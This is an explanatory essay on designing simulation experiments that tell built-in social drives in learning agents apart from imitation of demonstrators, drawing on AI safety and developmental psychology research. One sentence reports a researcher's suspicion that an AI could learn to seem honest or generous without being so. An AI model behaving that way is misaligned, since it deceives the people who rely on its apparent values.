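# Experimental designs that separate innate social drives from imitated demonstrator behavior

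## What the experiments try to separate

Some AI safety researchers propose giving artificial agents built-in social drives modeled on human ones, such as a drive that makes another agent's distress unpleasant. They would test candidate drives in simulations where agents grow up among others. But an agent that grows up among kind agents may behave kindly because of its drive or because it copied them. To separate these causes, an experimenter changes either the drive or the surrounding agents while holding the other fixed, and records which behavior remains.

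Suppose two agents in a small simulated world are on either side of a barrier, and only one has food. At every step, that agent either eats the food or passes it to its partner. Its designer gave it a drive that responds to a partner's hunger, but it also grew up among older agents that always shared. When it meets a hungry stranger, it passes the food. An agent without the drive might well do the same if it had grown up among the same elders and learned from them to give food to whoever is hungry. Watching this one agent pass food, however often, therefore can't show whether the drive caused the sharing.

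### Reward, policy and drive

The world in this example is close to one that Yoshida and Man (2025) built in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. They took the idea from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Their version has no elders to copy, so it shows what a drive does by itself.

Each of their two agents has an energy level, High or Low. High energy falls to Low with a probability of 0.1 at each step, and Low energy stays Low until the agent gets food. The agent with the food has a *policy*, a rule that gives the odds of each action (here, eating or passing) in each situation. It begins with no useful policy, and a procedure called reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The *reward function* steers this process: it is the rule that scores the agent's experience as good or bad. After each step it returns a number r, and the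 learning procedure adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. So the agent learns its policy, but it does not learn its reward function. The designer writes that beforehand, and learning leaves it as it was.

The reward function in this case pays for relief from need. Yoshida and Man give each energy level a discomfort D, equal to −ln 0.95 (about 0.05) when energy is High and −ln 0.05 (about 3.0) when it is Low. The reward is proportional to the fall in D from one step to the next. An agent that eats when its energy is Low therefore earns about 2.9 units, and it loses as much when its energy drops. If D covers only the agent's own energy, the agent has no reason ever to pass. Eating always leaves its energy High, while passing leaves High energy exposed to the one-in-ten drop and does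 nothing for Low energy. Now let the partner's discomfort count at half weight:

D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Yoshida and Man trained 20 agents from scratch under each condition. An added reward term made feeding a hungry partner worth about 1.5 units to the agent that did it. Agents with this term learned to pass food and kept both themselves and their partners alive for long periods. Agents without it rarely passed food, even when they could see the partner's energy level.

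The added term is a *social drive*, a part of the reward function that responds to other agents and is fixed before learning begins. It contains no instruction to pass food. The agent had to discover that passing food brings relief, so the sharing is learned even with nobody to imitate, and only the drive is built in.

A *social-instinct specification* is a description of one or more such drives that is precise enough to program, offered as a candidate for testing. The equation above is close to the simplest possible specification. Human drives are harder to specify. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, wants "legible pseudocode" for them that fits everyday behavior, evolution and the wiring of the brain. His main candidate, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), is a circuit that makes us enjoy the pleasure of people we like and the suffering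 of people we hate. *Social drives 1*, his follow-up, divides the circuit into four streams of reward, including "Sympathy Reward" and "Approval Reward". Byrnes calls the specific proposals speculative and "oversimplified at best", so they are worth testing.

A specification also has to state how the drive gets its information. Byrnes points out that people learn their concepts, so the genome cannot specify in advance which pattern of neurons will represent an insult or a friend in pain. Yoshida and Man at first avoided this problem by feeding the partner's true energy level into the reward function. In a later experiment, they hid the energy level and gave both agents the same outward "expressions" of it. The agent learned to decode its own expressions and then applied the decoder to its partner's. In that version, the weight on the partner's discomfort stays fixed, but the signal it multiplies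 depends on the learned decoder. Changing an agent's upbringing may therefore damage the drive's input without changing the drive itself.

The agent under test is the *learner*, and a *demonstrator* is an agent whose behavior the learner can watch and copy. Reinforcement learning does not by itself make an agent copy others, but agents can learn to do so. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of work at DeepMind, describes agents that follow an expert through a simulated world and remember the route afterwards. These agents could learn a new behavior from a single human demonstration, even though they had never trained on human data. Imitation could therefore plausibly explain behavior that might otherwise be attributed to an innate social drive.

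### Instincts plus experience

Interest in telling the two apart comes largely from Byrnes's proposal about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever intelligent work people and societies can do. Byrnes expects that an AGI built on the same principles as the brain would have a "reward function slot" in its source code (*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*). Programmers could put anything in that slot, and most choices would produce an agent indifferent to human welfare. One option is to work out humans' social instincts, remove the nastier ones where possible, and install the rest. Byrnes's formula, which he admits is somewhat oversimplified, is that appropriate innate social instincts plus appropriate life experience yield an AGI with prosocial goals and values.

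Byrnes argues that the second ingredient, raising the machine in a loving family, is not enough alone, because the effect of an upbringing depends on what is already there. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees with great kindness from birth, and some of these cases ended in terrible injuries. A loving family would not change a rock at all. Byrnes draws here on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a child who grows kind in response to kind parents has machinery that produces this response, and that a programmer who wants the same response in an AI has to build that machinery. Byrnes adds an example from existing software. If the reward function of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, always returns zero, the program will make random moves forever and never start to promote justice.

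The argument works well against the idea that an agent becomes kind just by being around kindness, but it shows less about how the agent will behave. MuZero with no reward learns nothing, whereas an agent rewarded only for its own meals may learn a great deal, including that sharing benefits it when its neighbors return favors. An agent with a general ability to copy may share because its elders did. Byrnes holds that today's language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation learning, which he regards as profoundly different from the way people imitate one another. So an agent without a social drive may still act kindly, at least while it stays in the setting where it grew up, though Byrnes expects the influence of that setting to fade later. A designer therefore cannot infer a social drive from kind behavior in a simulation.

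Whether a behavior comes from innate drives or imitation matters even when the behavior is right, because it will have to be right under other conditions too. Byrnes argues that if an AGI resembled humans in every respect, we could predict its conduct from our own. But it will not, since it is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and its copy of our instincts is unlikely to be complete. So we need a harder kind of argument, which requires knowing how instincts and experience combine and what each of them does.

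Byrnes considers a brain-like system that runs a thousand times faster than a brain and could go through the equivalent of twenty years of life in about a week. Thousands of hours of live contact with human caregivers would then take up most of the training time, and developers under commercial pressure to move quickly would want to cut those hours. Whether they could do so safely depends on how much the caregivers had been contributing.

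An experiment can show what happens to the behavior when each ingredient is missing, but the plus sign in the formula doesn't mean that the behavior can be divided into percentages. Suppose that a drive makes the partner's relief rewarding, but that fetching and delivering food takes so many steps that a learner never discovers the sequence without seeing it done. Removing either the drive or the demonstrators would then eliminate sharing, so it makes no sense to ask whether the drive contributed half.

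### What "innate" means in an animal and in a program

People who study animal behavior have argued over the word "innate" for well over a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) gives the theologian William Paley's definition of an instinct as a propensity "prior to experience and independent of instruction". Nest building was a favorite example, but Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, saw no evidence in birds' nests of anything beyond simple reasoning and imitation. A skeptic would say much the same about the food-passing agent. The dispute about birds is hard to settle because observers have to infer the instinct from the nest.

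Later critics doubted that the inference could ever succeed. In the 1920s, the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo held that to call a behavior hereditary, one would have to show a fixed pattern of behavior, the nervous mechanism that generates it, and a link from that mechanism to particular germ cells, which he thought nobody could do. Daniel Lehrman later argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that Konrad Lorenz's sharp line between instinctive and acquired behavior was untenable because internal and external influences interact throughout development. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* argues that people reason unreliably when they move from "this is an adaptation" to "this is innate" to "this does not depend on learning". By contrast, Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, defend a graded notion of innateness, in which a trait is innate to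 the extent that factors intrinsic to the organism at its origin cause it.

In a simulation much of this difficulty goes away. The designer wrote the drive, can inspect it, and knows that it was in place before the agent had any experience. The drive is innate in a sense that Paley, Northcott and Piccinini could all accept, and the source code provides the known mechanism with a known origin that Kuo despaired of finding. But an innate drive does not automatically make the behavior innate. Wallace's doubt still applies in a new form, because the drive may exist without causing the food-passing.

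In 1919, the psychologist Knight Dunlap pointed out that psychologists grouped behaviors by their outcome, gave the group a label such as "the instinct of pugnacity", and then reasoned as though the label had revealed something fixed in human nature. A programmer who names a line of code "compassion" and then sees agents help one another could make the same mistake.

One way to test whether a drive causes helping is to switch it off. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, did this in a corridor where an agent must fetch food from one end and carry it past a hazard to a partner at the other. A connection of adjustable strength feeds the partner's distress into the agent's own internal state. With the connection in place, the agent delivered the food every time. Cutting it ended all deliveries, and the partner finished with an energy of 0.02 instead of 0.27. Feeding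 in a false reading of the partner's energy also ended all deliveries, so the agent had been responding to the partner's actual condition. A sham operation that left the connection intact changed nothing. These results show that the drive causes the helping in this agent.

Sanyal also found that a drive can be present without producing help. When the agents burned energy faster and got less from their food, no tested strength of connection led to a rescue. A lack of sharing therefore doesn't show that the drive is missing or broken.

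The result does not carry over directly to an agent that learns among demonstrators, because Sanyal built the controller by hand and it learns nothing from its neighbors. As Sanyal points out, the connection was the only path by which the partner's state could affect the agent's choices, so cutting it was bound to end the helping. An agent with demonstrators could also learn to share from them. If it keeps sharing after the experimenter removes the drive from its reward function, the demonstrators may have taught it to. If it stops, the drive was necessary with those demonstrators, but the experiment does not show whether the drive would be enough to produce sharing with different ones.

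### What researchers have attempted

Aintelope is the project that set out most directly to test human-like instincts in simulation. Three members of the effective altruism community in Hamburg announced it in 2022, in response to Byrnes's call for someone to reverse-engineer human social instincts. They had already built a toy world with a simple learning agent and collected more than 60 candidate instincts. They first wanted to show that a fairly simple set of instincts can shape complex behavior in one agent, and to find out whether instincts shorten training. They then planned to show that a few instincts are enough to produce prosocial behavior in groups. Ideally, the agents would behave as if they held values such as altruism or honesty. Their stated aims did not include ruling out imitation, which is another possible explanation for prosocial behavior in groups of agents that can copy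 each other.

The group's *aintelope project update*, from early 2024, describes work on the software platform, experiments on learning with several instincts at once, and a grant that two members received from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research. It contains no result on prosocial behavior. The group has since released code for benchmark tasks on themes such as homeostasis, the regulation of internal needs. By 2026 the founder, Gunnar Zarncke, had funding for a different topic, which the Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke* page lists as "Unsupervised Agent Discovery", a method for finding agents inside complex systems without assuming beforehand where they are. The group seems to have published no result so far on its original aim of shaping prosocial behavior with a few instincts.

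As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a single specification with the full set of controls: learners with and without the drive, raised alone, raised among selfish experts, and exchanged between populations. Yoshida and Man come closest, comparing agents with and without the drive, but in a world that has no demonstrators. Work on other questions provides methods for some of the remaining controls. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) trained ten populations of six agents until each had settled into a pecking order, then moved groups of these experienced agents into 300 naive populations and measured how faithfully the newcomers' order passed to the residents. The procedure resembles cross-fostering, in which an experimenter raises a learner of one type among demonstrators that belong with another type, but the study had no built-in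 social drive to test.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents a method that tries to infer from an agent's behavior how much it values what others get and how much it pursues rewards of its own. Observing agents across several groups was crucial for separating the two. The method assumes that the observer already knows what the others want and that an agent's altruism stays the same across contexts. An experimenter who suspects that upbringing has shaped the altruism cannot take the second assumption for granted.

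## Rival explanations and the grid of conditions that tells them apart

A gift of food to a hungry stranger could have at least five causes. An innate drive may produce it, imitation of demonstrators may produce it, the two may act together in more than one way, or neither may be involved.

### Five explanations of one act

The *unaided drive* explanation is that the drive may be enough by itself, as it was for Yoshida and Man's agents, which learned to share without a demonstrator to copy.

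*Plain copying* requires no social drive. The learner passes food because its elders did, and it would have hoarded just as readily if they had hoarded. Copying can reproduce even behavior that comes from a drive in people. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes observes that language models behave, to some extent, like people with Approval Reward, his name for the drive that makes us enjoy the good opinion of our friends and idols. He attributes the resemblance to the models' training in imitating humans.

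In *copying for approval*, the learner has a social drive, but the drive responds to what admired agents feel about the learner, not to anyone's hunger. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur because the people he admires think wine is great. Bob enjoys their approval even when he only imagines it. A learner built like Bob would share if the agents it admires were generous and hoard if they were selfish.

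An *experience-dependent drive* responds to hunger but produces no sharing until the learner has had the right experience. The learner may first need to find out what hunger looks like, or to see how food gets from one place to another. Yoshida and Man measured an effect of this kind in a five-position corridor, where one agent had to carry food to the other. Agents that had the drive and could see their partner's expressions kept the pair alive for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps if their decoder had learned to interpret expressions, and for only 1,100 to 1,200 if it stayed random. Agents without the drive managed about 350 steps or fewer with either decoder. The decoder learned from the agent's own body, so the experience this drive needed did not have to involve another agent.

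Finally, *ordinary incentives* may produce the act without a social drive or copying. The agent may benefit because its partner returns favors, or because the partner is useful only while alive. A reward for curiosity can also draw agents together, as in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) and with the simulated fish in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (2023).

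### Does copying rest on reward?

Plain copying and copying for approval are rival explanations of why a learner copies. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that people imitate because they want to, and that this desire, conscious or not, "always ultimately arises from RL [reinforcement learning] reward signals". A language model in its first stage of training works differently. If the next letter in a text is "a", training directly makes the model more likely to output "a". A person who watches someone else's arm move learns to predict sights and sounds, and there is no simple way to translate these into commands to their own muscles. People also copy selectively. You are more likely to start skateboarding if someone you admire does, and less likely if someone you despise does.

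A person with no social drives would treat other people's behavior only as information. Byrnes imagines such a person watching a man named Ahmed stand in a queue and get ice cream. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream and will queue if they want some. If they don't, seeing Ahmed queue gives them no reason to join him.

Infants come to understand at around 8 to 12 months that objects still exist when out of sight. In a comment objecting to the post, one reader suggested that infants absorb this from adults who take it for granted, without choosing it for any reward. Kindness might spread the same way, in which case it could be sturdier than Byrnes's account implies.

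Byrnes replied that nobody has raised children among adults who think hidden objects vanish, so it is hard to see what evidence could show that children learn from their culture that such objects persist. He added that baby chicks behave as though hidden objects persist even if they have never met another animal. His better argument was that there is no culture where people are kind because meanness has never occurred to them. He said people choose each time they deal with someone, based on what they want. The reader conceded the general point but held to a narrower one, that early imitation may shape the brain's reward system, so some social drives could be products of culture.

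That smaller claim is hard to rule out for children. It is less plausible for an artificial learner whose reward function is fixed code, because upbringing can change only the signals that the code receives. Byrnes's argument from choice also has a gap, since someone may know how to be mean and still be kind out of habit.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2024) disputes the view that evolution gave people special mental machinery for learning and enforcing social rules. In her account, habit plays a large part, and young children rely on general learning processes that many animals share. For example, a child gives away a toy and gets a hug, or watches another child get one. After enough repetitions, giving itself feels good, and the child keeps doing it without expecting a hug. Children learn explicit ideas about what one ought to do later, largely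 from other people. Heyes calls the result a "cognitive gadget", a way of thinking that develops through social interaction during childhood.

She cites evidence that people learn which of two options a group prefers through the same dopamine-dependent mechanisms they use to learn which of two boxes earns points. This supports her claim about shared mechanisms. She also reports that children in China begin at age three to favor people they have seen helping others, while children in Germany begin at five. She would expect a difference between cultures, but no children were swapped between the countries, so the comparison can't show which feature of their upbringing mattered.

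Heyes thinks children start with a genetic "starter kit" that includes a tendency to attend to faces and voices and a heightened sensitivity to social rewards such as smiles and hugs. In an artificial learner, that sensitivity would be a term in the reward function that responds to other agents, so it counts as a social drive. She and Byrnes are therefore closer than the exchange in the comments suggests, since both start from reward and differ over how specific the built-in part has to be. An experimenter could test her account by leaving a learner its general liking for friendly responses and removing everything more specialized.

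The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Innateness in Mind* (2026) that people have an innate faculty for picking up norms and an innate bias toward imitating prestigious people. He infers that the bias is innate from how indiscriminate it is. For example, people wear what an athlete wears, even though the clothes did not make the athlete fast. Heyes offers a simpler explanation for children up to about five. They notice high-status people more because those people tend to be bigger and louder, and because others look at them.

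Heyes's critics have a stronger objection, which is that if a gadget for handling norms was useful, natural selection should have favored genes that made it easier to acquire, until it became an instinct after many generations. Heyes replies with the fear of snakes, a textbook case of learning that evolution has prepared us for. Snakes catch our attention more readily than flowers do, but a learned fear of snakes fades at the same rate as other learned fears. She concludes that evolution changed what we notice without changing the learning process. This is a good answer to anyone who posits innate machinery for reasoning about norms, but it doesn't count against innate social drives, because Heyes allows that evolution adjusted motivation as well as attention.

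Carruthers argues that believing something to be good can make it feel good, which would help the reader's case. In one experiment he cites, children who merely heard that one invented group was good and another bad formed matching attitudes, but pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things had no such effect. If he is right, a culture can change what its members find rewarding just by telling them what to value, though an artificial learner would work this way only if its design allowed it.

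The two accounts disagree most directly about a learner with no social drives that grows up among generous experts, in a world where giving away food leaves the giver worse off and brings nothing in return. Byrnes's account predicts that the learner will keep its food, while cultural absorption predicts that it will give it away. The outcome will depend partly on how the designer built the learner. A learner trained directly to match its demonstrators' actions will copy them much as a language model copies text, which would tell us little about children.

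### Building the grid

The smallest useful experiment compares learners that have the drive with *drive-off learners*, which are identical except that their reward function lacks it. Both groups must be able to observe the same things, because an agent that lacked the drive and also couldn't observe its partner's hunger might fail to share simply because it didn't know its partner was hungry. Yoshida and Man trained two groups that meet this requirement, since both could observe their partner's energy but only one had the drive. If the specification contains several social drives, drive-off learners must lack all of them. A learner that kept its approval drive would go on copying generous idols, and the experimenter would mistake this for plain copying. Further groups can restore the drives one at a time.

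Next, the experimenter varies the *rearing condition*, the company and experience that a learner has during training. Some learners grow up with no demonstrators. Others watch generous experts, and others watch *counter-normative experts*, which are just as skilled at getting food but break the norm by never sharing it. Crossing the three rearing conditions with the two settings of the drive gives a two-by-three grid. Learners without demonstrators still need a hungry partner to discover that passing food relieves the partner's hunger.

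Heyes proposes a similar comparison for human development, which she calls the poverty-wealth scheme. An ability shows signs of genetic inheritance if children's surroundings contain too little information to explain it, and of learning if they contain enough. Researchers who study children have to estimate how much information was available, but in a simulation the experimenter sets the amount and can also check whether the learner used it.

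The payoffs have to stay the same in all six cells. If the generous experts also traded food with the learner, sharing would bring the learner more food among them than among selfish experts, and ordinary incentives would produce the same results as copying. To prevent this, the same partner, following the same fixed rule, should receive the food in every cell, and the learner should be able to watch the experts but not trade with them.

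With these precautions and a learner that can copy, each explanation makes a definite prediction about whether the learner will share. The experience-dependent drive has two rows in the table because the necessary experience could be being around any competent agents or specifically seeing others share.

| Explanation | Drive on, no demonstrators | Drive on, generous experts | Drive on, selfish experts | Drive off, no demonstrators | Drive off, generous experts | Drive off, selfish experts |
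|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided drive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Plain copying | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Copying for approval | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Drive that needs competent company | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drive that needs to see sharing | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ordinary incentives, where sharing pays | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

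The prediction for approval-driven copying assumes that the hungry partner shows the learner no gratitude. A grateful partner could satisfy an approval drive directly, so the learner might discover sharing without a demonstrator. Its approval drive would then count as an unaided drive.

The table shows why an experiment needs the drive-off row. If a researcher tests only learners with the drive, and they share in all three rearing conditions, the unaided drive could explain the result, but so could ordinary incentives. If these learners share only after watching generous experts, plain copying explains the result as well as either account that involves a drive. Heyes makes a similar complaint about developmental psychologists, who ask whether an infant wants to help an adult or to engage with the adult, but seldom test the leaner possibility that the infant is restoring a predictable state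 of affairs. Including drive-off learners tests the leaner explanations of sharing.

A learner with the drive may share when it has no demonstrators but stop when selfish experts surround it, so a failure to share in the selfish-expert column would not show that the drive was missing. Carruthers points out that innate traits can change, as when people learn to like bitter tastes, which are innately unpleasant. The column measures how well sharing holds up against bad examples. The learners that had no demonstrators test whether the drive can produce sharing without any example.

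Learners' sharing may also have more than one cause. If they share without demonstrators when the drive is on, and share after watching generous experts when the drive is off, then either the drive or the examples alone can produce sharing. That result fits no single row of the table and need not be assigned to one.

Even the full grid cannot distinguish copying for approval from a drive that needs to see sharing. Both require a social drive and generous examples, so they have the same entries in all six cells. But they make very different predictions about what the learner will do later. A learner that copies for approval will be generous as long as the agents it admires are generous, whereas a learner with the other drive has learned how to relieve others' hunger, which will keep bothering it no matter who else is around.

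Cross-fostering can separate sharing for approval from sharing in response to another's hunger. The experimenter raises learners among generous experts and then moves them into a selfish population. Learners that shared for approval should begin to hoard as they come to admire their new companions, while those that responded to hunger should continue to share. Either kind might keep sharing for a while from habit, so the experimenter has to wait until the learners drop some arbitrary custom of the old group, such as its preferred route to the food. Alternatively, the experimenter can lower the generous experts' status with the learners, which should weaken copying for approval and leave the response to hunger intact.

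### What to settle before the first run

The experimenter first has to decide what counts as sharing, and Yoshida and Man's results show how much can depend on this. In their simplest food-passing world, one group of agents had the drive but could not see whether the partner was hungry. These agents passed food very often, which kept the partner supplied. A second group had the drive and could see the partner's state, and learned to pass when the partner's energy was low. If we count only passes made to a hungry partner, the blind group looks about the same as agents with no drive, probably because its partners were so seldom hungry, so a researcher who used that measure alone would have missed the drive's effect. It would be safer to record the total number of passes, the proportion of hungry moments that led to a pass, and the time the partner spent hungry, and to name the main measure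 in advance.

In some trials, sharing should go against the learner's interests. Byrnes warns against assuming that an agent which cooperates in the 95% of situations where cooperation serves its interests will also cooperate in the other 5%. An agent that cooperates only because of ordinary incentives would not. In other trials, no admired agent should be able to see the learner. Byrnes suspects that an AI would find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest, and the same may be true of generosity.

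Other prosocial behaviors need separate scores. Heyes describes experiments in which people who had lived under institutions that punished stinginess gave more money to other players in economic games, but were no more likely to punish players who gave little. She takes this as a sign that they had learned a narrow habit rather than a belief that giving is right. A learner could likewise come to share because of its social drive and to scold because its elders do, and a combined "prosociality score" would hide the difference.

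Once the measures are settled, each explanation needs a prediction that could fail, written down before anyone collects data. A test proposed by Heyes is a good example because two explanations predict different behavior from the same child. In several studies, children as young as 18 months to three years watched an adult move an object and then protested when a puppet moved it differently. Many psychologists see this as early enforcement of a norm. Heyes suspects that the children dislike the unfamiliar and expect to miss out on a reward. She proposes rewarding children beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If she is right, they should then protest when the puppet copies the adult, rather than when it moves the object differently. If the children are enforcing a rule, the rewards should make little difference.

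The experimenter also has to say what result would count against the specification. If the specification claims that a drive produces sharing unaided, the claim fails when learners with the drive and no demonstrators share no more than drive-off learners raised the same way. The plan should state the smallest difference in sharing that would matter and how many learners of each kind the experimenter will raise.

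Byrnes reasonably cautions that human drives may work differently without a human upbringing, but defenders of an experience-dependent drive could use this point to excuse almost any failure. The specification of such a drive should therefore define which experience the drive needs and how much is enough, for example a certain number of observed deliveries. If learners with this experience share no more when they have the drive than when they lack it, the specification has failed.

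Carruthers notes that in people it is extremely hard to tell learning from maturation that depends on experience. A simulation makes this easier because the experimenter can freeze one component and let the others learn, as Yoshida and Man did with their decoder. If the specification lists which parts must learn, and from what, the experimenter can check each part before attributing a failure to the drive.

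## Checking first that the learner can copy and that the drive works

The grid of conditions is informative only if the learner can copy and the drive can change behavior. If learners with a drive grow up among experts that never share, and share anyway, the drive may have withstood bad examples, or the learners may have ignored other agents altogether. If the drive is too weak to affect any choice, learners with it behave like drive-off learners in every rearing condition, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that upbringing matters more than drives do. Small preliminary tasks can reveal both faults before the full runs begin.

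### Hiding the expert

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) describes a test of whether an agent can copy an expert by following it and remembering its route. In a simulated world with several colored spheres, the agent earns a point for each sphere it enters in the correct order and loses a point for each wrong one. The order changes between episodes, so the agent has to discover it each time. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve. A scripted expert that knows the order visits the spheres in view of the agent. The agent gets no reward for imitation itself, so it learns to copy only because the expert's route earns points.

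To measure how much a trained agent depended on the expert, the team hid the expert for all of an episode, half of it or none of it. They call this *expert dropout*. They used it in training too, where the expert vanished and reappeared at random moments, so that an agent that remembered the route did better than one that merely followed. The *cultural transmission score* (CT) combines the results of the three conditions:

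CT = ½ × (A(full) − A(solo))/E + ½ × (A(half) − A(solo))/E

E is the expert's score. A(full) is the agent's score when it can see the expert throughout, A(half) is its score when the expert disappears halfway, and A(solo) is its score when it never sees the expert. If the expert scores 10, and the agent scores 9 with the expert always visible, 8 when the expert leaves halfway, and 2 alone, then CT is ½ × 7/10 + ½ × 6/10, or 0.65.

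An agent that ignores the expert does about equally well in all three conditions, so its CT is near 0. An agent that follows perfectly but can't score alone gets E when the expert stays, half of E when the expert leaves halfway, and 0 solo, so its CT is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If it also remembers the route after the expert leaves, it scores E in both conditions with an expert, and its CT is 1.

A higher CT does not always mean a better memory. The agent in the example lost only one point when the expert left halfway, while the pure follower lost half its score. The follower still has the higher CT because the agent in the example could earn 2 points alone, and the formula subtracts these from both terms. The team also warns that CT doesn't distinguish well between perfect following and a mixture of imperfect following and imperfect recall. The three scores are therefore worth reporting next to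 CT.

### Two ways to do the same thing

A learner could also get a high CT without copying, for example if the mere presence of another agent made it more active. The *two-option task* tests for this. The spheres always had two correct orders, one the reverse of the other, that were equally difficult and equally rewarding, and the expert demonstrated one at random. In 1,000 trials, every correct circuit the agent completed went in the expert's direction. An agent that had only become more active would have matched the expert's direction about half the time.

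The two-action task comes from research on animals. Suwandschieff, Wein and colleagues (2023), in *Two-action task, testing imitative social learning in kea (Nestor notabilis)*, used it with kea, a species of parrot, and defined imitation as copying "a novel or otherwise improbable act". The act must be improbable because if an animal would have pulled a lever anyway, its pulling the lever after a demonstration is little evidence of imitation.

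*Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information* (2022) describes a similar task with people. Adults and children watched a demonstrator open a four-layered puzzle box either row by row or column by column. They sat beside the demonstrator, at a right angle or opposite. As the title indicates, their viewpoint affected how much they learned. A copying check should therefore give the learner the same view of its demonstrators as it will have in the main experiment.

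A two-option task for sharing could offer two hatches for passing food to the partner, equally close and equally easy to open. Half of the learners would watch experts use the left hatch, and half would watch experts use the right one. A learner that uses the demonstrated hatch has copied how to deliver the food, but it may not have copied the decision to share. If it has a drive that responds to hunger, the drive may lead it to share, and it may use that hatch only because it has seen it work. If a drive-off learner makes the same choice, that is better evidence that it copied the sharing too, provided that sharing brings it no benefit.

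The DeepMind agent also copied mistakes. When the expert ran a wrong circuit for half an episode and then disappeared, the agent kept running that circuit, even though it lost points by doing so. In the peer-reviewed account of this work, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) attribute this to training the agent only with near-perfect experts. They expect that an agent trained with a variety of experts would learn whom to copy and when.

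In these experiments, it is useful for the learner to copy even mistakes, because plain copying can explain sharing at a loss only if the learner will copy acts that leave it worse off. A more selective learner might copy an expert's route to the food and ignore the expert's generosity, so copying useful routes is not enough to pass the check. The experimenter should add an arbitrary custom that slightly disadvantages the learner, such as a detour on the way to the food, and see whether the learner adopts it.

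It also matters what the learner copies. Bhoopchand and colleagues did not establish whether their agent had memorized a path or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the expert disappears while keeping their order the same. In a sharing experiment, the experimenter could move the hungry partner instead. A learner that has copied only a path will carry the food to where the partner used to be.

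### Where the ability to copy comes from

Bhoopchand and colleagues found that their agents needed several ingredients to learn to copy. Agents that lacked either a memory or an expert scored nothing. Agents that weren't also trained to predict the other player's position failed too, because they treated the expert as background noise. Agents whose expert never disappeared in training learned to follow it but could not recall the route afterwards. When a learner fails the copying check, these are the obvious things to inspect.

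This creates a problem for the grid. If learners acquire the ability to copy only around experts, those raised without demonstrators will lack it, and the rearing conditions will differ in more than the learners' exposure to sharing. One remedy is to start every learner with the same training, in a world where nobody is hungry and experts demonstrate only routes. Because these learners will have met other agents, "no demonstrators" would then mean no demonstrators of sharing.

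The experimenter should run the check even on learners that nobody designed to imitate, because a simple learner may pick up more from others than its designer expects. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) describes simulated agents that searched for rewards, either alone or while observing an expert. The observers needed only simple social cues to acquire flexible knowledge of their surroundings, without reasoning about the expert's mind.

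### What a low score can mean

The DeepMind team tracked CT throughout training in a small, flat world with four spheres, and saw four phases. At first the agent learned to move around and explore, and its score hardly improved. Next it learned to follow the expert, and CT rose to 0.75. In the third phase it began to remember the route after the expert had gone, and CT rose close to 1. Finally CT fell back toward 0 while the agent's score kept rising. By then the agent could find the correct order by experimenting on its own, and it ran the circuit more efficiently than the expert did.

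Bhoopchand and colleagues report that agents did not learn to experiment unless they had first learned from an expert. In a five-sphere version of the task, agents trained alone learned to avoid the spheres altogether. Someone who tested this agent only at the end of training would measure a CT near 0 and might wrongly infer that it had never needed a teacher.

A learner could go through the same phases with sharing. It would first copy generous experts, then discover how to deliver food without them, and eventually share just as often whether or not they are visible. Its CT at test would match that of a learner whose drive alone had taught it to share, so a low score at test does not show that the behavior was never learned from others. The experimenter should save copies of the learner throughout training and measure CT in each one, using tasks that never appear in training. A score that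 rises and then falls indicates that the learner depended on experts for a time.

The team also kept the agent's ability to copy from fading by enlarging the world whenever its CT passed a threshold. This meant the agent always had something new to learn from the expert, and its CT stayed above 0.7 for the rest of training. In a rearing experiment, occasionally adding a new route to the food might serve the same purpose.

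Scores can also be low because the expert does little that would help a learner. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tested copying in a world modeled on the game Minecraft, where agents gather materials, make tools and try to complete as many of 22 achievements as they can. They trained new learners alongside experts that the learners could see for the whole episode, for the first 50 steps or not at all. The experts were present and acting in every condition, so even a learner that could not see them could use the tools they left behind.

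| What the learner could see | Achievements without extra objective | Achievements with extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Expert never visible | 15.44 | Not listed |
| Expert visible for 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Expert always visible | 14.44 | 15.44 |

The extra objective trained learners to predict what other agents would do. The experts averaged 15.84 achievements. Putting these figures into the formula, with 15.44 as the solo score in both cases, gives a CT of −0.056 without the extra objective and −0.010 with it. Ye and colleagues give the same values in their text, although one caption attaches them to the wrong conditions. The margins are ±0.083 and ±0.080 respectively, so neither score is distinguishable from zero.

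Ye and colleagues may be right that existing methods of social learning are inadequate for their world, but their experiment could hardly have shown otherwise. Learners that never saw an expert did almost as well as the experts, so even a learner that matched the expert perfectly would have had a CT of only about 0.025, well within the margin of error. A test of copying needs a task that the expert does well and the learner does badly alone.

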